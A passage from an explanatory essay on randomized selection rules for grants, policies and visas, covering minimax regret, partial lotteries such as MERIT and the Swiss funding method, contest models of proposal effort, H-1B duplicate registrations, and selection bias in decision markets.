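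Let d be the fraction that the agency approves. If the average turns out to be B, the agency should have approved everything, and its regret is (1 − d)B. If the average turns out to be A, it should have approved nothing, and its regret is −dA. A higher d lowers the regret in the good case and raises it in the bad one. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

(1 − d)B = −dA, which gives d = B/(B − A).

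With A = −2 and B = 6, the agency approves 6/8, or 75 percent. Its maximum regret is 1.5 per application.

| Fraction approved | Regret if the average is 6 | Regret if the average is −2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This rule is called minimax regret. Another way to plan for the worst is maximin, which picks the option with the highest worst-case value. Maximin would reject every application here, because any approval might result in a loss. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers minimax regret because a decision with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth turns out to be.

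A weakness of the rule is that it uses only the two bounds. An agency that thinks −2 much more likely than 6 would still approve 75 percent. If applicants persuaded it that the best case was 18 instead of 6, it would approve 90 percent, even if nobody thought 18 at all likely.

Manski derives the formula for an infinitely large group and conjectures that it is a good approximation for sufficiently large finite groups. If the agency decides 100 applications by separate draws, the number it approves will usually be within nine of 75. It can also approve exactly 75, chosen at random. The regret falls because the agency splits the group, and the draw only decides which applications are approved. If the applications are alike, any other arbitrary way of picking 75 would limit the regret equally well, so the rule doesn't contradict the proof that a draw can't raise expected utility. Random selection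 has other advantages, such as giving similar applicants an equal chance.

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) describes an imaginary epidemic that shows the difference between deciding for many cases and deciding for one. Everyone in a community catches a fatal disease. Doctors have two treatments, one of which works, but they don't know which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the community is certain to save half. A single patient can't split the risk this way, because each person takes one treatment and either lives or dies.

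A government deciding on one indivisible national policy is in the patient's position. Suppose the policy is worth somewhere between −2 and 6. If the government adopts it, it can lose at most 2. If it adopts the policy with a probability of 75 percent, its maximum expected regret falls to 1.5, but it has a one in four chance of rejecting a policy that may be worth 6, a mistake three times as large as any that adoption could cause. If the government cares more about avoiding large mistakes than about lowering its maximum expected regret, it should adopt the policy outright.

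A government could divide some national policies, for instance by introducing a new school program in three quarters of its districts. This works only if the effects stay where the policy applies. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where they don't, since emissions from any one place affect the whole climate. The aquifer bill has the same problem. Lifting the limits for three quarters of the farms wouldn't protect the rest, because all the farms pump from the same aquifer.

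### Random approvals as experiments

If an agency approves similar applications at random, the approved ones are a fair sample of the group, so their results indicate how well the whole group would perform. The agency can then tighten its bounds and recalculate the fraction. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and illustrates it with a school district considering a summer program to prepare pupils for high school.

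Under the existing curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four high-school grades. The program's average could be anything from 0 to 4, so the district starts by giving the program to (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5 percent, of the pupils. A year later, 90 percent of them have completed their first grade. Their eventual average must now lie between 0.9 and 3.9, so the fraction rises to (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 40 percent. As results for later grades come in, it rises to 50 and then 70 percent. After four years the district knows that the program's average is 3.1 and gives the program to everyone.

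In an ordinary trial, a few subjects may bear a risk to benefit later patients. Here the district never gives up anything to learn, because each year it chooses the fraction that minimizes that year's maximum regret. The method does assume that pupils respond the same way every year.

Drawing from a wide pool could also help an institution estimate its average hidden loss, because the institution can check whether proposals near the top fall short of their scores by more than those lower down. It still learns nothing about proposals below the bar.

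### Three ways to set the odds

Manski's formula treats all applications in a group alike. Research funders have scores that differ between proposals and need a way to turn those scores into chances of being funded.

*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the funder's method, which starts from a statistical model that separates a proposal's quality from the strictness of the people who scored it. The model is used to calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is the average of the ranks it might truly have, weighted by their probabilities, and an interval that has a 50 percent probability of containing its true rank. The expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover becomes a provisional funding line. The funder accepts proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole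 interval is worse. Proposals whose interval includes the line enter a draw with equal chances.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to scores from a round of junior fellowships in February 2020. The medical panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method accepted five, rejected five, and left four in a draw for the last two places. The science and engineering panel also needed a draw among four proposals for two places, and the other three panels needed none. Heyard and colleagues used a 50 percent interval to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial, and they call this a "political choice". A wider interval would have put more proposals in the draw.

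They also simulated panels with known true ranks. The average squared error in the estimated ranks fell from 4.3 with simple average scores to 3.7 with the version of the model they recommend. This improvement comes entirely from the better estimates. The objection to draws applies fully to the Swiss method because it relies on a complete probability model. As Goldberg and colleagues point out, a funder who believes the model would do at least as well by choosing without a draw.

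MERIT, the method Goldberg and colleagues propose, needs no probability model, only a range of possible quality for each proposal, which could be as simple as its lowest and highest review scores. If one proposal's range lies wholly above another's, the funder treats it as better. If their ranges overlap, either might be better. MERIT then sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximize the expected number of truly best proposals funded under the worst-case ranking that fits the ranges. Maximin and minimax regret give the same result here, because under every ranking the best possible outcome is to fill all the places with the best proposals.

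Suppose four proposals have ranges of 7 to 9, 4 to 8, 3 to 6 and 3 to 6. With one award, only the first two proposals could be the best, so MERIT gives each a one-half chance. With two awards, the first proposal is certain to be among the best two, so MERIT funds it outright. Any of the other three might deserve the second award, so each gets a one-third chance.

So the larger budget has made the proposal at 4 to 8 less likely to win. The Swiss method has the same defect. When Goldberg and colleagues reproduced a Swiss selection from 2020, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 percent. They proved that no rule can always avoid such reversals and still be the best in the worst case, and they offer a version of MERIT that avoids them but does somewhat less well in the worst case.

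MERIT also has to satisfy a condition called ex post validity, which forbids the funder from accepting one proposal while rejecting another whose range lies wholly above it. A simple draw above a bar can break this condition. If all four proposals in the example entered an equal draw, one with a range of 3 to 6 could win while the one at 7 to 9 lost. Goldberg and colleagues think neither the funder nor the applicants would accept such a result.

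*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), by the same researchers, introduces another rule, the Clipped Linear Lottery, to deal with sudden jumps in a candidate's chance of winning. The paper illustrates the problem with eight candidates and two awards. One candidate wins outright and two others draw for the remaining award. One reviewer then raises a fourth candidate's score by a point, which lifts that candidate into the draw. Its chance jumps from zero to one third, and the chances of the two already in the draw fall from one half to one third. Funders adopted lotteries partly to make small score differences matter less, but a small difference can still matter a great deal at the edge of the draw.

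Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, the funder calculates each candidate's chance of selection from its score. The funder multiplies every score by the same number and adds the same constant, then raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. It sets the constant so that the chances add up to the number of places. Suppose four candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two places. With a multiplier of 2 and a constant of −0.6, their chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the score of 0.4 rises to 0.5, the constant changes to −0.7 and the chances become 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

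A smaller multiplier makes the chances steadier but gives more places to candidates with lower scores. Goldberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much this lowers the winners' combined score. Suppose a funder has 20 places for 100 candidates, each with five reviews scored from 0 to 1. It wants the candidates' chances to shift by no more than 1 in total when one review changes from 0 to 1. On average, the winners' combined score will then be at most 1.6 below that of the top 20, compared with up to 16 for a draw that ignores the scores. No other equally steady rule can guarantee a loss below about 1.3. The funder accepts this loss to gain stability, but it is a loss only if the scores are correct, as the calculation assumes.

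### Tests on real reviews

Goldberg and colleagues compared MERIT with the Swiss method and with ranking by raw average scores. In simulations built on a probability model like the Swiss one, MERIT did about as well as the Swiss draw and as a fixed choice based on the model. Ranking by raw averages did much worse because it didn't correct for strict and lenient reviewers. That correction mattered far more than whether the funder used a draw.

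The worst-case comparison used 353 Swiss grant applications and thousands of papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025. MERIT's guaranteed share of the truly best proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss method's. MERIT maximizes this guaranteed share, so it could not have done worse, and only the size of the gap is new information.

A funder that adopts MERIT still has to decide how unsure it is when it builds its ranges, and that decision largely determines how much it leaves to chance. With ranges from the Swiss statistical model, MERIT put 3.4 percent of the Swiss applications in the draw. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the same rule to the same applications, but built the ranges by filling in each missing review with the lowest and the highest possible score, the share rose to 26.9 percent.

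In their 2026 paper, they tested how steady the two older methods are. They searched each set of reviews for the one-point change to a single review that caused the largest total change in the candidates' chances, and recorded the largest change for any one candidate. For the conferences, they simulated choosing which accepted papers would be given as oral presentations.

| Reviews | MERIT, 10% selected | Swiss method, 10% selected | MERIT, 33% selected | Swiss method, 33% selected |
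|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Swiss grants | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

With 10 percent selected, changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under either method. MERIT was the steadier of the two at that rate, but not always at 33 percent. These are the worst cases the search found, and most one-point changes would have a smaller effect. The test built the ranges for both methods by leaving out one reviewer at a time, so the figure of 0.92 doesn't describe the Swiss foundation's own procedure. The Clipped Linear Lottery was much steadier than either method for the same loss in score.

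Steadiness can conflict with ex post validity. If every proposal has a very narrow range and no ranges overlap, ex post validity requires the funder to follow the ranking exactly. A tiny change in one score can then drop a proposal below the funding line and cut its chance of funding from 1 to 0. The Clipped Linear Lottery satisfies both conditions if the funder makes the ranges wide enough, which means calling fewer proposals clearly better than others.

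### When the top score is the problem

All three designs choose by lottery when scores are too close to call, and always fund a proposal that is far enough ahead. A large lead is unlikely to be noise, but funding clear leaders automatically exempts proposals such as the aquifer bill from the draw, just as a bypass would.

Suppose the forecasters put the aquifer bill's effect on the welfare index between 2.8 and 3.2 points. Nine other bills have ranges of 1.5 to 2.5, and the remaining 90 all have ranges below 1.4. The aquifer bill's range lies above all the others, so MERIT is certain to pass it. A quantilizer drawing from the top ten passes it one time in ten. The other nine times, it adopts a bill with a clearly lower forecast, which violates ex post validity.

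MERIT would produce a different result if the ranges covered true value instead of the forecast index. With a range of −5 to 3.2, the aquifer bill would overlap the nine bills below it. Any of these ten might then be the best, and MERIT would give each a one in ten chance, as the quantilizer does. But the government would have to know that this bill's range should extend so far down. Funders usually build ranges from disagreement among reviewers, and the forecasters don't disagree about the aquifer bill because they are all predicting the same index, and predicting it correctly. Adding more forecasters would make the range narrower.

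A government that suspects a gap in its index but doesn't know which bills exploit it could lower the bottom of every range by 8 points. Every range would then overlap every other, and MERIT would draw from all 100 bills with equal probability, ignoring the forecasts. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on large hidden losses being rare, but MERIT can't use that information.

Manski's rule can also lower the approval rate for the highest-scoring applications, because an agency can set different bounds for different groups. Suppose it gives these applications a worst case of −18 instead of −2 and leaves the best case at 6. Their approval rate falls from 75 to 25 percent, which may be lower than the rate for applications with middling scores. The agency needs a reason to suspect the highest scorers as a group, but it doesn't need to know which of them are bad.

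A funder that wants some of both protections could cap every proposal's chance below 1. Under a Clipped Linear Lottery capped at 0.8, for example, small changes in a review would still have small effects, and even the highest-scoring project would be rejected one time in five. This would lower the chance of funding a dangerous top-scoring project by only a fifth, and it would turn away some outstanding applicants at random. For most research grants, where a bad project wastes little more than its budget, ex post validity is probably worth more than the cap. When a policy could empty an aquifer, the selection rule should not guarantee that the option with the highest forecast wins.

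## How proposers respond when a draw replaces a ranking

The quantilizer theorem assumes a fixed list of proposals, but people write proposals with the selection rule in mind. When a draw replaces a ranking, they have less reason to maximize one proposal's score and more reason to submit several.

### How much work a proposal is worth

Faculty at leading US universities spend about 19 percent of their research time writing grant proposals, according to a survey that Gross and Bergstrom (2019) cite in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. They model a funder who can't see how valuable a research idea is and ranks the written proposals instead. Researchers can strengthen a proposal by spending more time on it, but most of that time is lost to science. Each researcher chooses the amount of time that brings the largest expected gain, given what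 the others do.

Suppose 100 researchers have ideas worth 1 to 100, a proposal of a given quality takes everyone the same effort to write, and reviewers rank the proposals without error. The funder has ten grants. The researcher whose idea is worth 90 would put in effort worth up to 90 to win one, so the ten researchers with better ideas must each put in about 90 to stay ahead. Their ideas are worth 95.5 on average, which leaves a net gain to science of about 5.5 per grant.

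If the funder instead lets 50 proposals qualify and draws ten winners, qualifying gives a researcher only a one-in-five chance of a grant. The researcher whose idea is worth 50 would spend at most 10 on that chance, so the 50 researchers with better ideas spend about 10 each. The last column of the table adds a private reward, such as a promotion, worth 20 to anyone who wins a grant.

| Rule | Average value of funded ideas | Time spent per grant | Net gain per grant | Net gain if winners also get a private reward |
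|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 win 10 grants | 95.5 | 90 | 5.5 | −14.5 |
| Top 50 enter a draw for 10 grants | 75.5 | 50 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| Top 50 win 50 grants | 75.5 | 50 | 25.5 | 5.5 |

The last two rows are identical, which illustrates Gross and Bergstrom's main result that the net gain per grant depends on the share of proposals that qualify for the draw, not on the share the funder can afford to fund. With fewer grants, each qualifier is less likely to win, so the time worth spending on qualifying falls in proportion. The private reward makes researchers work harder without changing who wins. With that reward included, the strict ranking does science more harm than good, and the funder would do better to hand out the money at random.

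In this simplified version, a draw among all 100 would do best, because nobody would spend anything and the average idea is worth 50.5. Gross and Bergstrom assume, more realistically, that a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea, so a low bar can remove poor ideas with little waste. They conclude that a competition is most efficient when it weeds out low-value ideas without ranking the good ones. A lottery with several tiers, in which better proposals get better chances, falls between a ranking and a simple draw in both value and waste.

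Two reforms fit Gross and Bergstrom's view that the size and number of prizes determine how hard people work. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched to short preliminary proposals, which barely reduced the total workload. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application form, and researchers then spent more time on their applications. But neither reform involved a lottery, and Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data comparing the waste under rankings and lotteries. They also assume a fixed range of ideas, although a draw may attract different people.

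In the example, even the researcher with the best idea, who would win under a ranking, loses nothing from a draw. That researcher nets 10 under either rule, because the saved effort exactly offsets the lower chance of winning. The other 49 qualifiers do better under the draw. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2022) study who gains from a similar change to university entrance exams. They prove that giving everyone in a range of ranks the same score, and assigning places among them at random, benefits everyone if and only if it benefits the best performer in the range.

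Using Turkish admissions data, Krishna and colleagues estimated that pooling a large share of the lowest performers would leave every applicant at least as well off. Participants in a laboratory version mostly behaved as predicted, although a few just above the pool earned slightly less. This pool was at the bottom of the ranking, but a quantilizer's is at the top.

An institution that cares about applicants' time still has to decide how much quality to give up to save it. Yan (2024), in *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests*, models applicants who choose whether to make an effort. Effort is easier for abler people, so everyone above some level of ability makes it. That cut-off determines both how able the winners are and how much effort applicants waste, and it is almost impossible to improve one without worsening the other. If the institution gives enough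 weight to wasted effort, its best rule always includes some randomness. It could reach the balance it wants by deliberately misreading applicants' performance with a certain probability and adjusting only that probability.

### More people try to reach the bar

A draw also changes who does the work. In the example, the ten best researchers cut their spending from 90 to 10, because effort beyond the bar no longer improves their chances. The 40 with ideas worth 51 to 90, who wouldn't have entered the strict competition, now find it worthwhile to reach the bar and spend 10 each.

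Replacing a ranking with a draw among applicants who meet a set standard can raise total performance. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) considers a large group of identical applicants whose performance the funder observes exactly. Suppose there are grants for a quarter of them, each grant is worth 100, and performance x costs an applicant x². Under a ranking, competition drives the winners to a performance of 10, which costs them the full 100, and the other three quarters stay out. Average performance is 2.5. If the funder instead sets a bar at 5 and draws the winners from those who reach it, every applicant spends 25 for a one-in-four chance at 100, and average performance doubles to 5.

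Applicants spend the same total time under both rules here, whereas the savings in Gross and Bergstrom's model depend on differences between applicants. Valvassori Bolgè also finds that the draw raises total effort only when the funder measures performance precisely. When measurement is noisy enough, a ranking gets more effort from applicants, because noise already weakens the reward for effort and a draw would weaken it further. Most funders justify lotteries by saying they can't measure quality precisely, which is when a lottery is worst at motivating applicants.

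If the effort improves proposals, an institution may welcome this result. If it only inflates their scores, the draw cuts the inflation in the winning proposals from 10 to 5, but four times as many applicants now inflate their scores. The institution still benefits, because its own losses come from the winners. But the base distribution becomes less trustworthy, because every proposal in it is now inflated.

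### Gambling on a high score

Applicants who can't raise their average score can still make their scores more variable. A weak applicant has little to lose by trying something that will probably fail but might earn a very high score. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) studies contestants who are either strong or weak. Each can choose any gamble over scores of zero or more, as long as the average score equals the contestant's ability.

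In their example, each of eight contestants has an even chance of being strong, with an ability of 2, or weak, with an ability of 1. If nobody gambled, a contest for two places would select strong contestants 98 percent of the time. With gambling, the figure falls to 67 percent, because weak contestants risk very low scores for a chance to beat strong ones. Contestants who gamble can score as high as 6, three times a strong contestant's ability.

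If the organizer approves the five best performers and draws two winners from them at random, the highest score anyone tries for falls to 2.4. The winners are still strong 67 percent of the time. The draw therefore removes much of the gambling without lowering the quality of the winners. Fang and Noe prove that this holds as long as the approval stage stays selective enough for weak contestants to keep challenging strong ones. In the example, approving six lowers the share of strong winners only to 66 percent, but approving seven lowers it to 57 percent.

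The draw reduces risk-taking, but it doesn't bring back the 98 percent. Reducing risk-taking matters when the risks themselves do damage, as when a fund manager gambles with clients' money. A fixed scoring cap has the same effect if the organizer treats all scores above it as ties and sets the cap no lower than a strong contestant's ability.

### Faked scores

Some applicants raise their score without changing anything the institution cares about. Parents give false addresses to get a child into a better school, and doctors have exaggerated how ill their patients are to move them up transplant lists. Organ donations in Germany fell by 20 to 40 percent after a transplant scandal of this kind, according to Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (2025).

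Suppose each faked point costs an applicant 5 percent of a grant's value. If a funder accepts every proposal that scores 70 or more, anyone with a true score between 50 and 70 gains by faking the difference. If a score of 70 brings only a one-in-four chance of a grant, only applicants with true scores between 65 and 70 gain. The draw gives fewer applicants a reason to cheat, but those just below 70 can still raise their chance from zero to one in four by faking a point or two.

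Perez-Richet and Skreta look for the best rule under which nobody gains by faking. Under such a rule, faking a higher score must never raise the chance of winning by more than the cost of faking it, as a fraction of the prize's value. If faking each point costs 5 percent of that value, the chance could rise steadily from zero at a score of 60 to 100 percent at 80. The Clipped Linear Lottery, which Goldberg and colleagues designed to keep chances stable, has this shape, so with a small enough multiplier it would discourage faking too. But the funder would sometimes accept a proposal scoring 65 and reject one scoring 75.

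The proposer who can fake points most cheaply determines how steeply the chance of winning can rise with score without making faking worthwhile. If software cuts the cost of a faked point from 5 percent of the prize to 1 percent, the chance can rise by only one percentage point per point of score. It would then take the whole scale from 0 to 100 to go from no chance to certainty, and a proposal scoring 80 would have a chance only 10 percentage points higher than one scoring 70.

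These models don't cover the aquifer bill, whose forecast was honest. Its sponsors raised the index by actually pumping the water, so a rule that makes faking unprofitable would not have stopped them.

### Buying more tickets

Under a strict ranking, ten copies of the second-best proposal still lose to the best one, but in a draw each extra copy raises its sponsor's chance of winning. If ten sponsors have one entry each, every sponsor has a 10 percent chance. If one of them adds nine slight variants that also clear the bar, that sponsor holds 10 of 19 entries and has a 53 percent chance. If the other nine do the same, everyone is back at 10 percent and the institution has 100 proposals to read instead of ten.

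Duplicates undermine the quantilizer's guarantee by changing the base distribution. When the government draws from the top tenth of its 100 bills, the aquifer bill has a one-in-ten chance of passing. Suppose its sponsors submit nine variants that score almost as well. The list now has 109 bills, and the top tenth consists of the ten aquifer bills and most of one other. The chance that one of the aquifer bills passes is now 92 percent.

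The theorem still limits expected hidden loss to 1/q times its average over the base distribution, but the sponsors have raised that average. If each aquifer bill has a hidden loss of 8 points and the other bills have none, the average rises from 0.08 to 0.73 points per bill, and the limit rises from 0.8 to 7.3. A limit that depends on what people submit offers little protection once one sponsor supplies a large part of the submissions.

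This happened in the United States with the H-1B visa, which lets employers hire foreign workers for skilled jobs. Demand exceeds an annual cap, so employers register the people they want to hire, and a lottery selects which of them can apply. Until 2024 the government drew from registrations, so a person registered by five employers had five chances.

SHRM's *FY 2024 H-1B Data Underscores Need Modernization US Immigration System* reports 780,884 registrations and 110,791 selections in the H-1B visa lottery for fiscal year 2024. Multiple registrations for the same person had risen by 147 percent in a year. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs the lottery, suspected that some companies were working together to improve a candidate's odds. It opened fraud investigations, revoked petitions and began referring cases for prosecution.

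The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), a rule that took effect in March 2024, changed the lottery to select people instead of registrations. Each person now has one entry, no matter how many employers register them. Eligible registrations fell from 470,342 for fiscal year 2025 to 343,981 for 2026, according to USCIS figures in Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* (2026). The average number of registrations per person fell from 1.06 to 1.01 over the same period.

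The decline also had causes other than the change of rule. The government raised the registration fee from $10 to $215, which made employers more selective, according to Mondaq's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*. The number of different people registered also fell from about 442,000 to 339,000 between 2025 and 2026, which a ban on extra entries alone would not explain. But the low number of registrations per person suggests that duplicates nearly disappeared once they stopped improving anyone's odds.

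For fiscal year 2027, the government replaced equal chances with a selection process that favors higher-skilled and higher-paid workers, according to USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4*. A registration gets one entry at the lowest of four wage levels and four at the highest, according to *Weighted Odds*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Registrations fell by another 38.5 percent, to 211,600, and only 17.7 percent of those selected were at the lowest level, according to USCIS figures in The Pioneer's *H-1B visa registrations drop 38.5% in FY 2027*. Adams and Reese, another law firm, attributes the change in employers' behavior partly to a new $100,000 fee for workers hired from abroad.

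The weighted draw resembles Gross and Bergstrom's lottery with tiers and uses the wage level as its proxy. An employer can't cheaply fake a salary it has to pay. But the level also depends on the job category and location, so an employer might gain by describing the same job differently.

### Applications that cost almost nothing to write

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a strong proposal is evidence of a good idea because good ideas take less work to write up well. AI systems now do much of this work. Valvassori Bolgè cites figures showing that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60.4 percent in a year, and those for its Advanced Grants by 37 percent between 2024 and 2026. He notes that people have linked the surge to AI, which may reduce the effort needed to write a proposal to almost nothing, and that studying this would require a different model from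 his.

In the example with 100 researchers, the bar is less effective when qualifying proposals are easy to write. The researcher whose idea is worth 50 stayed out of the draw because a one-in-five chance didn't justify the effort of writing a qualifying proposal. If writing one takes no effort, everyone submits one, and the draw is in effect among all the ideas anyone can think of.

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. Researchers had been submitting large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, and one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency ranks applications rather than drawing lots, so the limit mainly protects its reviewers' time. In a draw, the same limit would be too loose, because the sponsor with ten entries among nine rivals could still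 submit six and have a 40 percent chance.

A lottery makes it more rewarding to send in another application. A funder that can't read all its applications may still want one, and Goldberg and colleagues note that many funders already cite shorter panel discussions as a reason for adopting lotteries. A funder that adopts a lottery because it gets too many applications needs some other way to limit entries.

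### Deterring harmful applications

A low chance of approval can also keep bad proposals away. In Manski's model of a regulator, people apply if their expected private gain exceeds the cost of applying. The regulator knows how common harmful activities are but can't tell which applications are harmful. Its best policy may be to approve the highest share of applications that still makes harmful ones unprofitable to submit.

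Suppose applying costs 1. A good activity is worth 10 to society and 14 to the applicant. A harmful one is worth −2 to society but 2 to the applicant, and four in five potential applicants have a harmful one. If the agency approves everything, everyone applies, and society loses 0.6 per potential applicant. If it approves half of all applications at random, applicants with harmful activities can expect to gain only 1, which doesn't exceed the cost of applying, so they don't apply. Those with good activities still do, and society gains 0.8 per potential applicant even though the agency rejects half of the good applications.

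This is an exception to the rule that a draw can't raise expected utility, because that rule assumes a fixed set of proposals. But random approval isn't always better. If half of the potential applicants had good activities, approving everything would bring 3 per person and approving half at random would bring 2.

Manski's result also depends on good activities being more profitable for the applicant than harmful ones, which may well not be true of the aquifer bill. If the harmful activity were worth 20 to the applicant instead of 2, only an approval rate of 5 percent or less would deter it, but applicants with good activities would already have given up at about 7 percent.

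Deterrence also weakens when applying costs less. If the cost of applying in the original example falls from 1 to 0.1, the approval rate must fall from 50 to 5 percent to keep harmful applicants out, and the gain to society falls from 0.8 to 0.08. A fee would work better than the draw. If applying costs 1 and the agency charges another 1, harmful applicants stay away even if approval is certain. The agency can then approve everyone who applies, and society gains 1.8, because the fee only moves money from applicants to the agency.

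### Limits, merging and fees

A fee is less suited to preventing duplicates. For the sponsor with nine rivals, the first entry brings a 10 percent chance and the second adds 8.2 points. A flat fee high enough to make the second entry unprofitable would therefore take more than four fifths of the first entry's value, even from honest sponsors who enter only once. It would be better to make the first entry free and charge for the rest, though any fee favors sponsors with more money.

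An institution can deter weak applications without charging a fee by barring rejected applicants from the next round. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (2024) models this for researchers who know how good their ideas are and are deciding whether to submit them. Suppose next year's application has an expected value of a fifth of a grant. A researcher who would lose it after a rejection should apply this year only if the chance of success is above one in six. In a lottery, the ban should apply only to applicants whose proposals fall below the bar for entering the draw, because banning those who lose the draw would punish them for bad luck.

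A limit of one entry per sponsor restores the 10 percent chance without disadvantaging honest sponsors, if the institution can identify the sponsor. The H-1B lottery went wrong because different employers could each register the same person, and the government fixed this by counting each person once, using passports to identify them. Policy bills have no equivalent identifier, so a bill's backers can get around the limit by asking nine friendly organizations to submit the variants.

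Merging near-duplicates solves that problem, because the institution treats all bills that lift the pumping limits as one entry, whoever sends them in. It must merge them before it sets the bar, or the copies will push other bills out of the top tenth. Someone also has to decide how similar two proposals must be to be merged, and sponsors will write variants just different enough to stay separate. If the sponsor is known but has good reasons to submit several proposals, the institution can let them share the weight of a single entry. Ten variants would then have a tenth of a ticket each, so submitting more could not raise the sponsor's total chance.

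None of these remedies controls what sponsors do before they submit. Suppose each of 100 sponsors has an AI system write 1,000 bills. On average, one bill in 1,000 has a hidden loss like the aquifer bill's, and such bills get the highest forecasts. If every sponsor submits only the bill with the highest forecast, about 63 of the 100 submissions will carry that loss. A draw among them does little good, because the sponsors have already done the optimizing that the institution was trying to avoid.

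How hard sponsors search for a high-scoring bill depends partly on how the qualifying score is set. If only the top tenth qualifies, nobody knows in advance what score will be enough, so every extra point improves a bill's chance of qualifying. If the institution instead announces a fixed minimum score beforehand, sponsors can stop searching once they have a bill safely above it. They may still submit the bill with the highest forecast, but the extra points don't improve its chance in the draw.

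## Random choice in decision markets

When a betting market supplies the scores, the rule for choosing among proposals affects those scores. Traders are paid only for bets on the option the institution adopts, so their bets depend on which option that will be and on what its adoption would reveal. Making the decision partly random can correct this, which improves forecasts of the welfare index but does not account for anything the index omits.

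### How a decision market works

Suppose a government wants to know how a relief bill would affect its welfare index. It opens two markets. A "pass" contract pays one dollar for each point of the index in five years if the bill passes. A "fail" contract pays the same if the bill fails. Traders buy and sell both until a closing date, and the government then compares the prices. If the pass contract costs $97 and the fail contract $95, traders expect the index to be two points higher with the bill, and the government passes it. It then cancels all trades in the fail contract and returns the money, because nobody can observe what the index would have been without the bill.

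With 100 rival bills, the government would open a market for each, adopt one bill and cancel the bets on the other 99.

### What an adoption reveals

The price of a pass contract forecasts the index in cases where the bill passes. This can differ from the index that passing the bill would cause. Suppose every trader knows that the relief bill raises the index by two points. Without the bill, the index will be 100 if the economy stays healthy and 90 if there is a recession, and the two are equally likely. The finance ministry decides whether to pass the bill, and it knows more about the economy than the traders do. It passes the bill in 80 percent of cases where a recession is coming and in 20 percent of the others.

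If the bill passes, the chance of a recession is 80 percent, and the pass contract is worth 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 102 = $94. If it fails, the chance is only 20 percent, and the fail contract is worth $98. Someone comparing the prices would infer that the bill lowers the index by four points. The traders haven't made a mistake, because anyone who priced the contracts by the bill's effect alone would pay $97 for a pass contract and lose $3 on average.

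Hanson calls this decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he explains that it arises only when traders set prices, new information then arrives, and someone decides using that information. His remedies are to let officials with inside knowledge trade, to announce the moment of decision clearly, or to let the prices decide. In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructs a worst case in which the prices favor keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss. He tried many other assumptions about how the two outcomes are correlated and found such reversals rare.

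The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight thinks the problem is more serious, and the two argued about it in a series of posts. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A day before trading closes, the organizer reveals which kind B is. The organizer then flips the coin with the higher price, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Before the organizer reveals B's kind, B is the better purchase even though A is more likely to land heads. If B turns out to always land tails, its price collapses, the organizer flips A, and buyers of B get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders bid B far above A.

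The prices were right by the close, which came after the reveal, so Dynomight proposed a version in which the decision may come before the reveal. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer decides at once and a 1 in 30 chance of the reveal. If traders expect B to keep the higher price until one of these happens, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents, and half the time the organizer will flip B even though A was the better choice.

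Hanson agrees that nobody should act on such prices. He would open a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. That works if the important information comes from outside the market. Other critics reply that trading can produce the bias by itself. If traders come to believe that a costly monument gets approved only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy and the pass contract is worth more. Its higher price then helps the monument pass.

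### When lying pays

Canceled bets also give traders a reason to misreport. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market forecasts are 60 percent for developer A and 80 percent for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert corrects only A's forecast, the manager hires B, cancels the market on A, and pays the expert nothing. The expert does better by raising A's forecast to 70 percent and pushing B's below that. The manager then hires A, the expert collects for improving A's forecast, and the false report about B costs the expert nothing because that market is canceled.

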